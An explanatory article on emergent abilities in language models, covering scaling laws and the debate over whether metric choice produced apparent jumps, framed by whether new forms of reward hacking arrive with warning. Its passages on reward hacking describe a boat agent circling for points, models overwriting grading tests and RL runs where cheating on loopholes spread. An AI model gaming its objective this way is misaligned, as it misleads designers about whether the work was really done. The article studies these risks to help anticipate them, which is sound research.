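# Emergent abilities and whether new ways of gaming an objective arrive with warning

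## What do emergence, gaming an objective and warning mean?

An emergent ability is one that larger AI models have and smaller ones lack, and that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. Researchers use the term mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Gaming an objective, which most researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well on the measure that designers gave a system to maximise without doing what they wanted. This often takes skill, so if new abilities can appear without warning, new ways of gaming the objective might too.

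### Scale, loss and scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. Later stages train the model to follow instructions or to solve problems for a reward.

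In pretraining, the loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, and lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens.

Scale refers to the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the training compute (C), which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens needs about 10^22 operations. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

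Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when data is plentiful, loss is proportional to N^(−0.076). Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. On the same formula, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Most later work uses a form with a separate term for data:

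L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is a floor that remains at any scale, and researchers estimate the other constants from training runs. The regularity is real but can be hard to see in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recovered it from models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after a thorough search over training settings such as the learning rate. They found no visible law when they tried 4 settings at each scale, but an accurate one when they tried 256.

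An individual ability may improve abruptly even when the loss curve is smooth, because the loss averages over every kind of text and a particular skill, such as three-digit addition, affects very few tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes a theory that models learn many separate skills, each perhaps abruptly. In this theory, models acquire the skills at different times because some appear more often in the data than others, so their combined effect on the loss looks smooth.

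### Sharpness and unpredictability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and most later work uses their definition. They inferred that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted the ability. They also described a typical curve, with performance near chance up to some threshold of scale and well above chance beyond it. Emergence therefore came to imply two properties, sharpness and unpredictability, though either can occur without the other. Sharpness means that the ability appears over a narrow range of scale. Unpredictability means that nobody could have predicted from earlier measurements where it would appear. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, still treats the two together, describing abrupt improvements and their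 inherent unpredictability.

Induction heads are sharp and predictable. An induction head is a small component inside a language model that continues repeated patterns: if the text has contained A followed by B, and A comes up again, the head raises the probability of B. These heads form abruptly, early in pretraining. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size b (how many stretches of text the model processes per update of its parameters) and the context size c (how many tokens each stretch holds). They found that the number of updates before the heads form is close to

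e^13.26 / (b^0.37 × c^0.62)

With 16 stretches of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula predicts the change after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 stretches, it predicts the change after about 780 updates, but those use about 400 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the formula to runs in which they had watched induction heads form, so it can predict when a known change will come in a new run, but it would not have helped someone who didn't already know about induction heads.

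Performance can be unpredictable without jumping suddenly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares two research groups' results on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Both groups trained models on the same collection of web text, but their setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. As the loss fell, the score followed a clean trend in one group's results and went up and down in the other's. Neither score jumped, but a forecast based on one setup would have failed for the other. Of the 46 tasks in one group's results, only 18 improved smoothly and predictably. Some of the other 28 showed a sudden breakthrough, while the rest got worse with scale, reversed direction, scattered widely or had no trend.

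Unpredictability is a more basic problem than sharpness for anyone hoping for warning of a dangerous ability. A sharp increase makes it worse because it leaves less time between the first visible change and the full ability.

### Proxy and true objectives

Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they give a system something measurable to maximise. The measurable quantity is the proxy objective, and what the designers want is the true objective. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, to train an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The true objective was to finish the race quickly, but they rewarded the agent for the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon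 where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its score averaged 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write P(π) for the average reward that policy π earns on the proxy and T(π) for what it earns on the true objective. The pair of objectives is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

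P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

In CoastRunners, π could be a policy that races to the finish and π′ the one that circles in the lagoon. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every pair of objectives is hackable when all policies are allowed, including randomised ones. The only exceptions are trivial cases where the two objectives rank all policies the same way or one of them scores all policies equally. More useful safe proxies exist only when the set of policies is restricted.

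The theorem concerns which policies exist, not whether an actual system will find a bad one, which is what matters for warning. An exploit strategy is a particular way of gaming an objective, such as circling in the lagoon, using a bug in a simulator or overwriting the test that grades a program. It is reachable for a system that can find it and carry it out often enough to gain from it.

Whether a system can reach an exploit depends partly on its surroundings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if there had been no lagoon or if the targets had been in slightly different positions. It also depends on skill, since the agent had to time its turns to match when the targets reappeared. In reinforcement learning, it depends on search too, because training can reinforce a strategy only after the system has tried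 it. Suppose a model finds an exploit in one of every 1,000 attempts on average. A training step that samples 16 attempts at a problem has a 1.6 percent chance of including the exploit, and one that samples 64 has a 6.2 percent chance.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) supports this with 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with loopholes in the grading. Cheating became widespread sooner when models made more attempts per problem. But the rate of cheating before training did not by itself determine when this happened. Some models that began with a higher rate took much longer, and a model that hardly cheated at the start could discover the exploit and quickly use it more often. A low starting rate is therefore weak evidence that a model won't learn an exploit during training.

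### Capability and propensity

A system may be able to use an exploit but seldom do so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports experiments in which systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers are expected to examine propensities as well as capabilities as sources of risk.

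A test that finds no cheating does not show whether the model lacks the skill to cheat or has the skill and does not use it. If it lacks the skill, a more skilled successor may cheat on the same test. If it has the skill, a change in its training or instructions could lead it to cheat with no gain in skill. How skilfully models cheat and how often they cheat also need not rise together. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), more capable models game objectives in more sophisticated ways, but the evidence on whether they do so more often is mixed.

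### Four axes of suddenness

A change is sudden only relative to something that is increasing, and the literature uses at least four such axes.

- Model size. Researchers compare models of similar design with different numbers of parameters or amounts of training compute. The 2022 claims of emergence were about this axis.
- Training time within one run. Here the comparison is between checkpoints, saved copies of one model at different stages. Induction heads are abrupt on this axis. Deng and colleagues measured the onset of cheating on it too, as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheat.
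- Successive model releases. A new release usually differs from the last in size, data, later training and tools all at once, so a jump between the two is hard to assign to any one cause.
- Number of attempts. The model stays the same and simply tries more often. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt has a 1 percent chance of showing up in 100 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 10,000.

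Results on one axis do not settle what happens on another. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads formed abruptly within a training run, but their timing did not depend on model size, so a comparison of fully trained models of different sizes would show no sudden arrival. On the attempts axis, the first incident can surprise everyone even though the model has not changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that measured how readily a small sample of queries drew out rare harmful behaviours, and used this to forecast the risk at up to 1,000 times as many queries. That forecast is useful for one model but leaves open what the next model will do. Similarly, Deng and colleagues used a few smaller runs in the same environment to predict the median onset of cheating in unseen training setups to within 11.3 percent. Their method forecasts when known loopholes will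 take over, but it cannot identify the loopholes a later model will discover.

Even "model size" can mean either parameter count or training compute. Wei and colleagues note that the language model Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, but used similar training compute. If Chinchilla had an ability that Gopher lacked, the ability would seem to come from shrinking the model on a plot against parameters, and to appear at constant scale on a plot against training compute.

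### What counts as warning

A precursor is a measurable change that regularly comes before an ability or an exploit strategy appears. Warning requires more than a precursor. A sign must exist in a weaker system or an earlier checkpoint, someone must measure it, someone must understand what it means, and there must be time left to act.

Signs of a new ability can appear before ordinary scores improve. In one well-studied case, called grokking, a small network learns a form of arithmetic. Its accuracy on unseen problems stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply. The internal mechanism that will produce the right answers develops gradually while accuracy is still near chance.

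Whether anyone sees such a sign depends on what they track. Someone who tracked only the boat's score in CoastRunners would have thought it was racing very well. Knowing what to track inside a network is even harder. Researchers found the gradual measure for grokking by taking apart the finished network and then looking back through its earlier checkpoints. Before the jump, nobody would have known which of the network's many internal quantities to watch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all demonstrations of internal early warning are retrospective in this way.

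There can be too little time to act on a warning even when everything else is in place. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the internal change came only slightly before the model got better at recalling repeated patterns. Repairs can also lag behind detection. Deng and colleagues cite reports that exploits and loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them.

The conditions can fail separately, so two people may agree that a precursor existed and still disagree about whether there was any warning. The question is whether, when a more capable system finds a new way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, weaker systems will already have shown signs of it that someone measured and understood in time to act.

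## Were the early jumps produced by the way answers were scored?

Researchers first reported emergent abilities in the large language models of 2020 to 2022. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford argued that the models had been improving gradually and that much of the apparent suddenness came from the scoring rules. If a small model that scores zero is already partway to an ability, a better measurement could detect that progress and give warning.

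### The jumps reported in 2022

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers could predict a large model's loss before training it, but not which specific abilities it would have. The researchers compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day.

Ganguli and colleagues cited three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, while the 13-billion model got 8 percent right and the 175-billion model 80 percent. They also cited MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing earns 25 percent. Models in DeepMind's Gopher family scored under 30 percent below 6 billion parameters, and the 280-billion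 model scored 60 percent. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose very little as the models grew a hundredfold, then went from 6 to 13 percent as they doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. These abilities are harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful ones might arrive in the same way, and that studies of small models might then miss them.

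Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of such cases later in 2022 and plotted the scores against training compute. Most cases used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model gets no further training. Their arithmetic test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Scores stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations for GPT-3, at 13 billion parameters, and about 10^23 operations for Google's LaMDA models, at 68 billion parameters.

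The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did little better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggested that the model might be at a disadvantage in tasks that involve looking back and comparing two passages because it processes text in only one direction. But PaLM, a later family of Google models with the same one-directional design, scored above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about eight times GPT-3's compute. More scale helped, even though GPT-3's flat curve and one-directional design had made it plausible that it would not.

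Some techniques for getting better answers also worked only in large models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. With LaMDA, this technique beat ordinary prompting only at about 10^23 training operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion.

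Wei and colleagues did not treat these sizes as fixed properties of the abilities. On 14 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance even though GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Another team soon produced instruction following in a model with 11 billion parameters. The sizes are also imprecise, because developers train only a few models per family. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and PaLM has none between 62 and 540 billion. An ability reported to emerge in PaLM at 540 billion parameters could have appeared anywhere in that ninefold range.

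### Doubts in the original paper

Wei and colleagues, whose paper made emergence famous, also raised the main objection to it. Many of the reported jumps were scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is identical to the correct one. They warned that with long answers, exact match could make many small improvements look like a sudden one, and that scoring only the final answer could do the same for problems with several steps.

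"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" argues that the way answers were scored is at best part of the explanation. A jump in final-answer accuracy does not explain why the intermediate steps became better than chance. Scores also jumped on classification tasks such as MMLU and Word in Context, where the model only picks from a few options and doesn't have to get a long string right.

They checked the idea in two ways. The first used six tests from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In three of the six the model writes an answer, and in the other three it chooses one. For each test they measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answer as well as its score. In models up to about 27 billion parameters, the scores were close to chance but the loss was already falling on all six tests, so the small models were improving in a way that did not affect their scores. On the written tasks,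 though, the loss curve still bent visibly at the model size where the score rose sharply, and the researchers found no way to predict that size from the loss.

The three multiple-choice tests show how a model can improve without scoring better. A model picks the option it gives the highest probability, so its score depends on the gap between the right option and the wrong ones. In the smaller models, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together. They separated at about the model size where the score rose.

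The second check rescored three written tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit based on how similar an answer is to a reference answer. The jumps still appeared at the same model sizes.

### How a smooth loss can produce a steep score

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) expressed the doubt about metrics as a mathematical model and tested it. The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

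They start by supposing that a model's loss per token on some task falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. With positive constants c and a,

loss = (c / N)^a

Because the loss on a token is −ln p, the probability of the correct token is

p = exp(−(c / N)^a)

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match, so every token must be right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, then

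accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (c / N)^a)

The alternative they propose is token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, its expected value is

expected errors ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics compare as follows.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
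| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Edit distance is linear in the per-token error rate, so lowering that rate by 0.1 always removes an average of half an error from a five-token answer. Exact match is nonlinear because every token must be correct. Raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.25 to 0.5 adds only 3 percentage points to accuracy, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30.

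The formula also gives the shape of the curve. Accuracy is exp(−L × loss), so halving the loss replaces the accuracy with its square root. Starting from the first row of the table, successive halvings raise accuracy from 0.001 to 0.03, 0.18, 0.42 and 0.65, while the expected number of errors falls from 3.75 to 2.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying N by the same factor, so these points are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis that researchers normally use for scale. The accuracy curve is flat at first and then climbs without a sharp jump. The rise looks much more sudden if the only models available are those at the first and fourth points, where accuracy is 0.001 and 0.42.

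Accuracy rises later when the answer is longer. Making the answer four times as long lowers accuracy as much as making the loss four times as large, so the loss must halve two more times for the model to reach the same score. On a logarithmic axis, the curve keeps its shape but moves to the right, which leaves more of the small models on the flat part. The curve's steepness depends on a, the rate at which the loss falls.

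The GPT-3 addition scores fit this formula quite well. If accuracy is 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion, the loss per token must have fallen 11-fold, whatever the length of the answer. This makes a about 0.93. At 6 billion parameters, the same curve gives an accuracy of 0.6 percent, which agrees with the reported figure of under 1 percent for models below that size. A single smooth curve can therefore account for what looks like a sudden jump. The test is weak, though, because two of the three figures fix the curve and the third is only an upper limit.

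The calculation also assumes that the loss on addition falls smoothly and much faster than the overall loss. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for the overall loss was 0.076, and with that exponent the same increase in parameters would lower the loss by only 18 percent. The scaling laws for the overall loss do not guarantee a smooth, faster fall on addition. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law as an illustration and say that their argument does not depend on that particular form. It does depend on the loss on the task itself falling without a jump.

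### Thresholds and multiple choice

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps on multiple-choice tests to discontinuous scoring. The formula p^L doesn't apply to these tests because the model gives a single short answer. Each question is scored 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.10 to 0.49 leaves the score at 0, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score to 1.

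The Brier score is a continuous alternative. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct one, so lower is better. Raising that probability from 0.10 to 0.49 improves the score from 0.81 to 0.26, and raising it further to 0.51 improves the score only to 0.24.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, gives the general form. Let Z be a continuous measure of how well a model of a given size does on a task, and let τ be a pass mark. The test then reports

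A = P(Z > τ)

and A can change sharply even when the distribution of Z moves smoothly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises steeply around one metre.

The chance of passing a threshold rises more steeply when performance varies less around its average. Suppose an athlete has to clear a 100-centimetre hurdle, and the heights of the jumps have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. As the average jump goes from 90 to 110 centimetres, the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from 2 to 98 percent. If the standard deviation is 20 centimetres, the chance only goes from 31 to 69 percent. Similarly, if the questions on a multiple-choice test differ a lot in difficulty, models will start getting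 them right at different sizes, and the overall score will rise gradually. The score jumps only if models start getting many questions right at nearly the same size. Discontinuous grading therefore allows a sharp rise in the average score but does not produce one by itself.

Wei and colleagues had argued that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because classification tasks jumped too. Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford answer part of this defence by showing that multiple-choice grading can also make a smooth improvement look sudden. The jumps had also appeared on metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, but these metrics can still be steep. BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one to four words, so one rate of zero makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores zero, because it contains no run of four words. In the Stanford team's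 simulations, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.10. Their analysis does not cover BLEURT, on which the jumps had also appeared.

### What a small test cannot detect

The resolution of a test is the smallest success rate it can detect. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1 percent. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.001, as in the first row of the table. The chance that it gets all 100 questions wrong is

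0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

so nine times out of ten the test reports zero, and the model seems unable to do the task at all. It takes about 3,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one success.

Scoring the same 100 answers token by token gives much more information. A model that guesses digits at random gets each one right with probability 0.1, so it makes 4.5 errors on average in a five-digit answer. A model with p = 0.25 makes 3.75. Over 100 answers, this difference is about six times the sampling error, so it is easy to see. Under exact match, the same improvement raises the success rate from 0.00001 to 0.001, and a test this small will probably miss this early progress because both models are likely to score zero.

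Small test sets affected some of the original claims more than others. One of the BIG-Bench tests that Wei and colleagues examined had only 32 questions. Guessing on a test that size, with four options per question, gives 25 percent, plus or minus about 8 points. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports testing GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems for each arithmetic task, enough that a success rate of 0.001 should produce about two correct answers. The flat part of GPT-3's addition curve is therefore due more to the steepness of exact-match scoring than to a shortage of questions.

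Schaeffer and colleagues also point to having too few models at the large end. They say that this, together with a nonlinear or discontinuous metric and low resolution, can fully explain sharp and unpredictable changes.

### Three tests of the explanation

#### GPT-3 arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues derived three predictions from their formula and first tested them on four models from the GPT-3 family that the public could query at the time. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

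- Scoring the same answers by edit distance instead of accuracy should turn the jump into a smooth improvement. It did. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits had shown the familiar jump, and edit distance improved steadily with size.
- Adding more test questions should reveal that small models have a low but real success rate. With the larger test, every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match.
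- Longer answers should reduce accuracy roughly geometrically, as p^L implies, and increase edit distance roughly in proportion to length. Both patterns appeared.

In the first result, the researchers held the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring rule. This was enough to make the jump appear or disappear, so the jump in accuracy could not be evidence of a sudden change in the answers. The second result contradicts the claim that the smaller models lacked the ability. The evidence that the ability improves smoothly is weaker, because the curve has only four models and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. A sudden change between those two sizes would look the same as a gradual one.

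#### BIG-Bench

The second test covered claims about many tasks and model families at once. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that emergence should appear under every reasonable metric if it was a property of the task and model family together, but mostly under a few metrics if the choice of metric produced it.

They first screened published BIG-Bench results with an emergence score that the benchmark's creators had devised. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest performance across model sizes, divided by the typical change in performance from one size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). It is negative if the best performance comes at a smaller size than the worst. If five models, from smallest to largest, perform at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the emergence score is 4. If they perform at 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.50, it is 31, because nearly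 all of the rise comes in one step.

Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks prefer, at most 5 showed possible emergence. The score can flag noisy curves too, so the researchers also used a list of cases that a person had judged to be emergent. This was the work of Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, who listed 67 BIG-Bench tasks. On these labels, emergence appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple-choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. (A news article from Stanford, Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), gives 29 metrics, 25 of them without emergence. It described the preprint, and the figures here come from the published version.)

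The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it doesn't account for how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics. If most do, most emergent cases will fall under them whatever the cause. The researchers reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, so emergence could have appeared under the others but didn't.

Rescoring individual cases is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with LaMDA, whose outputs were available. The jumps it had shown under multiple-choice grading disappeared when they rescored the same tasks with the Brier score. They could not repeat this with PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private. This leaves a large gap, because 42 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks in Wei's list first emerged in a PaLM model.

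"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises the possibility that some reported jumps were due to chance. It counts about 220 BIG-Bench tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations. If random noise produced a convincing jump in only one combination in a thousand, a search through all of them would still find about 88.

#### Vision networks

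For the third test, the researchers tried to create emergence in image-processing networks, where, as far as they knew, no one had observed abrupt new abilities.

One experiment used autoencoders, small networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff. For some cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

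The other experiments used the all-or-nothing rule. Networks that recognise handwritten digits improved without a jump when the researchers scored each digit separately, but appeared to jump when credit required every digit in a set to be right. The arithmetic is the same as for addition. A network that gets 70 percent of digits right has a 3 percent chance of getting ten in a row right, while one that gets 99 percent right has a 90 percent chance. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, showed the same effect when classifying several handwritten characters in a row.

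These experiments prove that the choice of metric alone can produce what looks like a published emergent ability, but they cannot show that this happened in the language models. The researchers picked their metrics to produce jumps, whereas most people who test arithmetic use exact match because they care whether the answer is right.

### What the argument shows and what it assumes

A jump in accuracy is not, by itself, evidence of a jump in what the model has learned. For GPT-3's arithmetic and the LaMDA tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues also show that improvement looks gradual when the same outputs are scored with another reasonable metric. They explicitly do not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and claim only that some of the reported ones appear to be products of the analysis. Three years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concluded that the choice of metric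 explains some cases but not all.

They also do not deny that large models can do things small ones can't. A calculator that is right 3 percent of the time is useless, even if it gets half the digits right. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and credit for 37 doesn't help. Partial credit also requires choosing how to measure closeness. If the correct answer is 378, then 376 and 978 have the same edit distance because each has one wrong digit, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600. Edit distance measures progress towards writing the right string, which may not be the progress someone cares about.

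The formula p^L assumes that each token is right or wrong independently of the others. The researchers state in a footnote that this is untrue. For instance, when a model adds numbers, one mistake in carrying can make the next digit wrong too. They also state in an appendix that the error rate is not constant across tokens. With five tokens and p = 0.5, independence gives an accuracy of 3 percent, but if the errors always came together, accuracy would be 50 percent. The expected number of errors is 2.5 in both cases, because averages add up whether or not the errors are related. So the linear metric, unlike the formula for accuracy, does not depend on independence.

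Long answers can also depart from the formula because some tokens are much harder to get right than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a minority of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and cites an estimate that these make up about 9 percent of a text. Suppose a model gets each of the 9 key tokens in a 100-token answer right 90 percent of the time and hardly ever misses the rest. The whole answer is then right 39 percent of the time, and adding more routine tokens barely changes this. Accuracy would depend on the number of difficult decisions rather than on length itself. The simple formula was good enough for the short sums in the GPT-3 experiment, since accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the number of digits.

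The last assumption is that someone knows the correct answer, which is needed to calculate the probability of the correct token or count the errors. This is trivial for addition, but many tasks have no single correct string. Two working programs can have few tokens in common, so a program's distance from a reference solution may be a poor measure of how close it is to working. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that exact match fails an answer for any wrong token, while in most language tasks the error that matters is one that commits the output to a meaning from which the model can't get back to the right answer.

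The steps towards a result may be unknown even when the result is easy to check. Windows on Theory notes that people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before anyone has solved it. The Stanford team could look for partial success at addition because they knew which digits to expect. An exploit that nobody has thought of yet has no reference answer and no known steps that could earn partial credit.

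## Do some abilities still appear abruptly when the score is smooth?

If scoring rules produced the early jumps, a smooth score should remove them. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that it did for GPT-3's arithmetic and a few LaMDA tasks. Other researchers have since tried smooth scores on other tasks, and some jumps remained. Most of the new evidence comes from testing checkpoints saved during training, which provide many more data points than the handful of model sizes in the early comparisons.

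### Scores plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Each was trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 70 checkpoints per model.

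Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. The usual definition of emergence is based on model size, which is awkward because a small, well-trained model can beat a much larger one. LLaMA-13B, for example, outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

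On eight of their twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K set of mathematical word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. With L for the loss and η for the threshold, the pattern is

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

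where f(L) grows as the loss falls.

To check whether the scoring caused this, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability the models gave to the correct option began to improve only below the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task.

With more than two options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, measured against 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. If A, B, C and D are correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, half the error, though neither model distinguishes right options from wrong ones. A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by learning to spread its probability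 evenly. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in LaMDA, where the probabilities of right and wrong options at first moved together.

Du and colleagues apply this to the LaMDA tasks where the jumps had disappeared under the Brier score. By their reading of the published plot, only the largest model did better than an even spread on any of the four tasks. This weakens the case that the smaller models were improving, but doesn't refute it. An overconfident model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40 percent of the time has a Brier score of 1.2, which is worse than an even spread, even when 40 percent is well above chance.

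Under the continuous metrics, scores are flat above a loss of 2.2 and climb below it. The researchers describe the climb as gradual, so their results support a threshold more than a sudden jump. The value 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. They could not look for the threshold in the Pythia or LLaMA model families, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's developers had released no intermediate checkpoints.

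### The survey's reanalysis

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes how smooth the results of the original GPT-3 rescoring are. When Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a larger test set reveals steady improvement, they plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. The survey points out that accuracy on the longer answers still went from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent by the largest model. It also objects that Schaeffer and colleagues said their formula matched the data qualitatively but reported no statistical test.

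The increase is certainly large, but with such a wide gap between the two largest models, neither axis can show whether it was sudden.

The survey objects to the cutoff used in the BIG-Bench analysis. According to the survey, the Stanford team counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100, and scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too. It gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The range is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5. This falls below even the survey's looser cutoff of 20, which suggests that the emergence score detects jumps poorly when there are few models. The screening could well have missed some cases. But the Stanford team also used Wei's hand-labelled list, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, and again found emergence under only a few metrics.

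### Sudden learning in small language models

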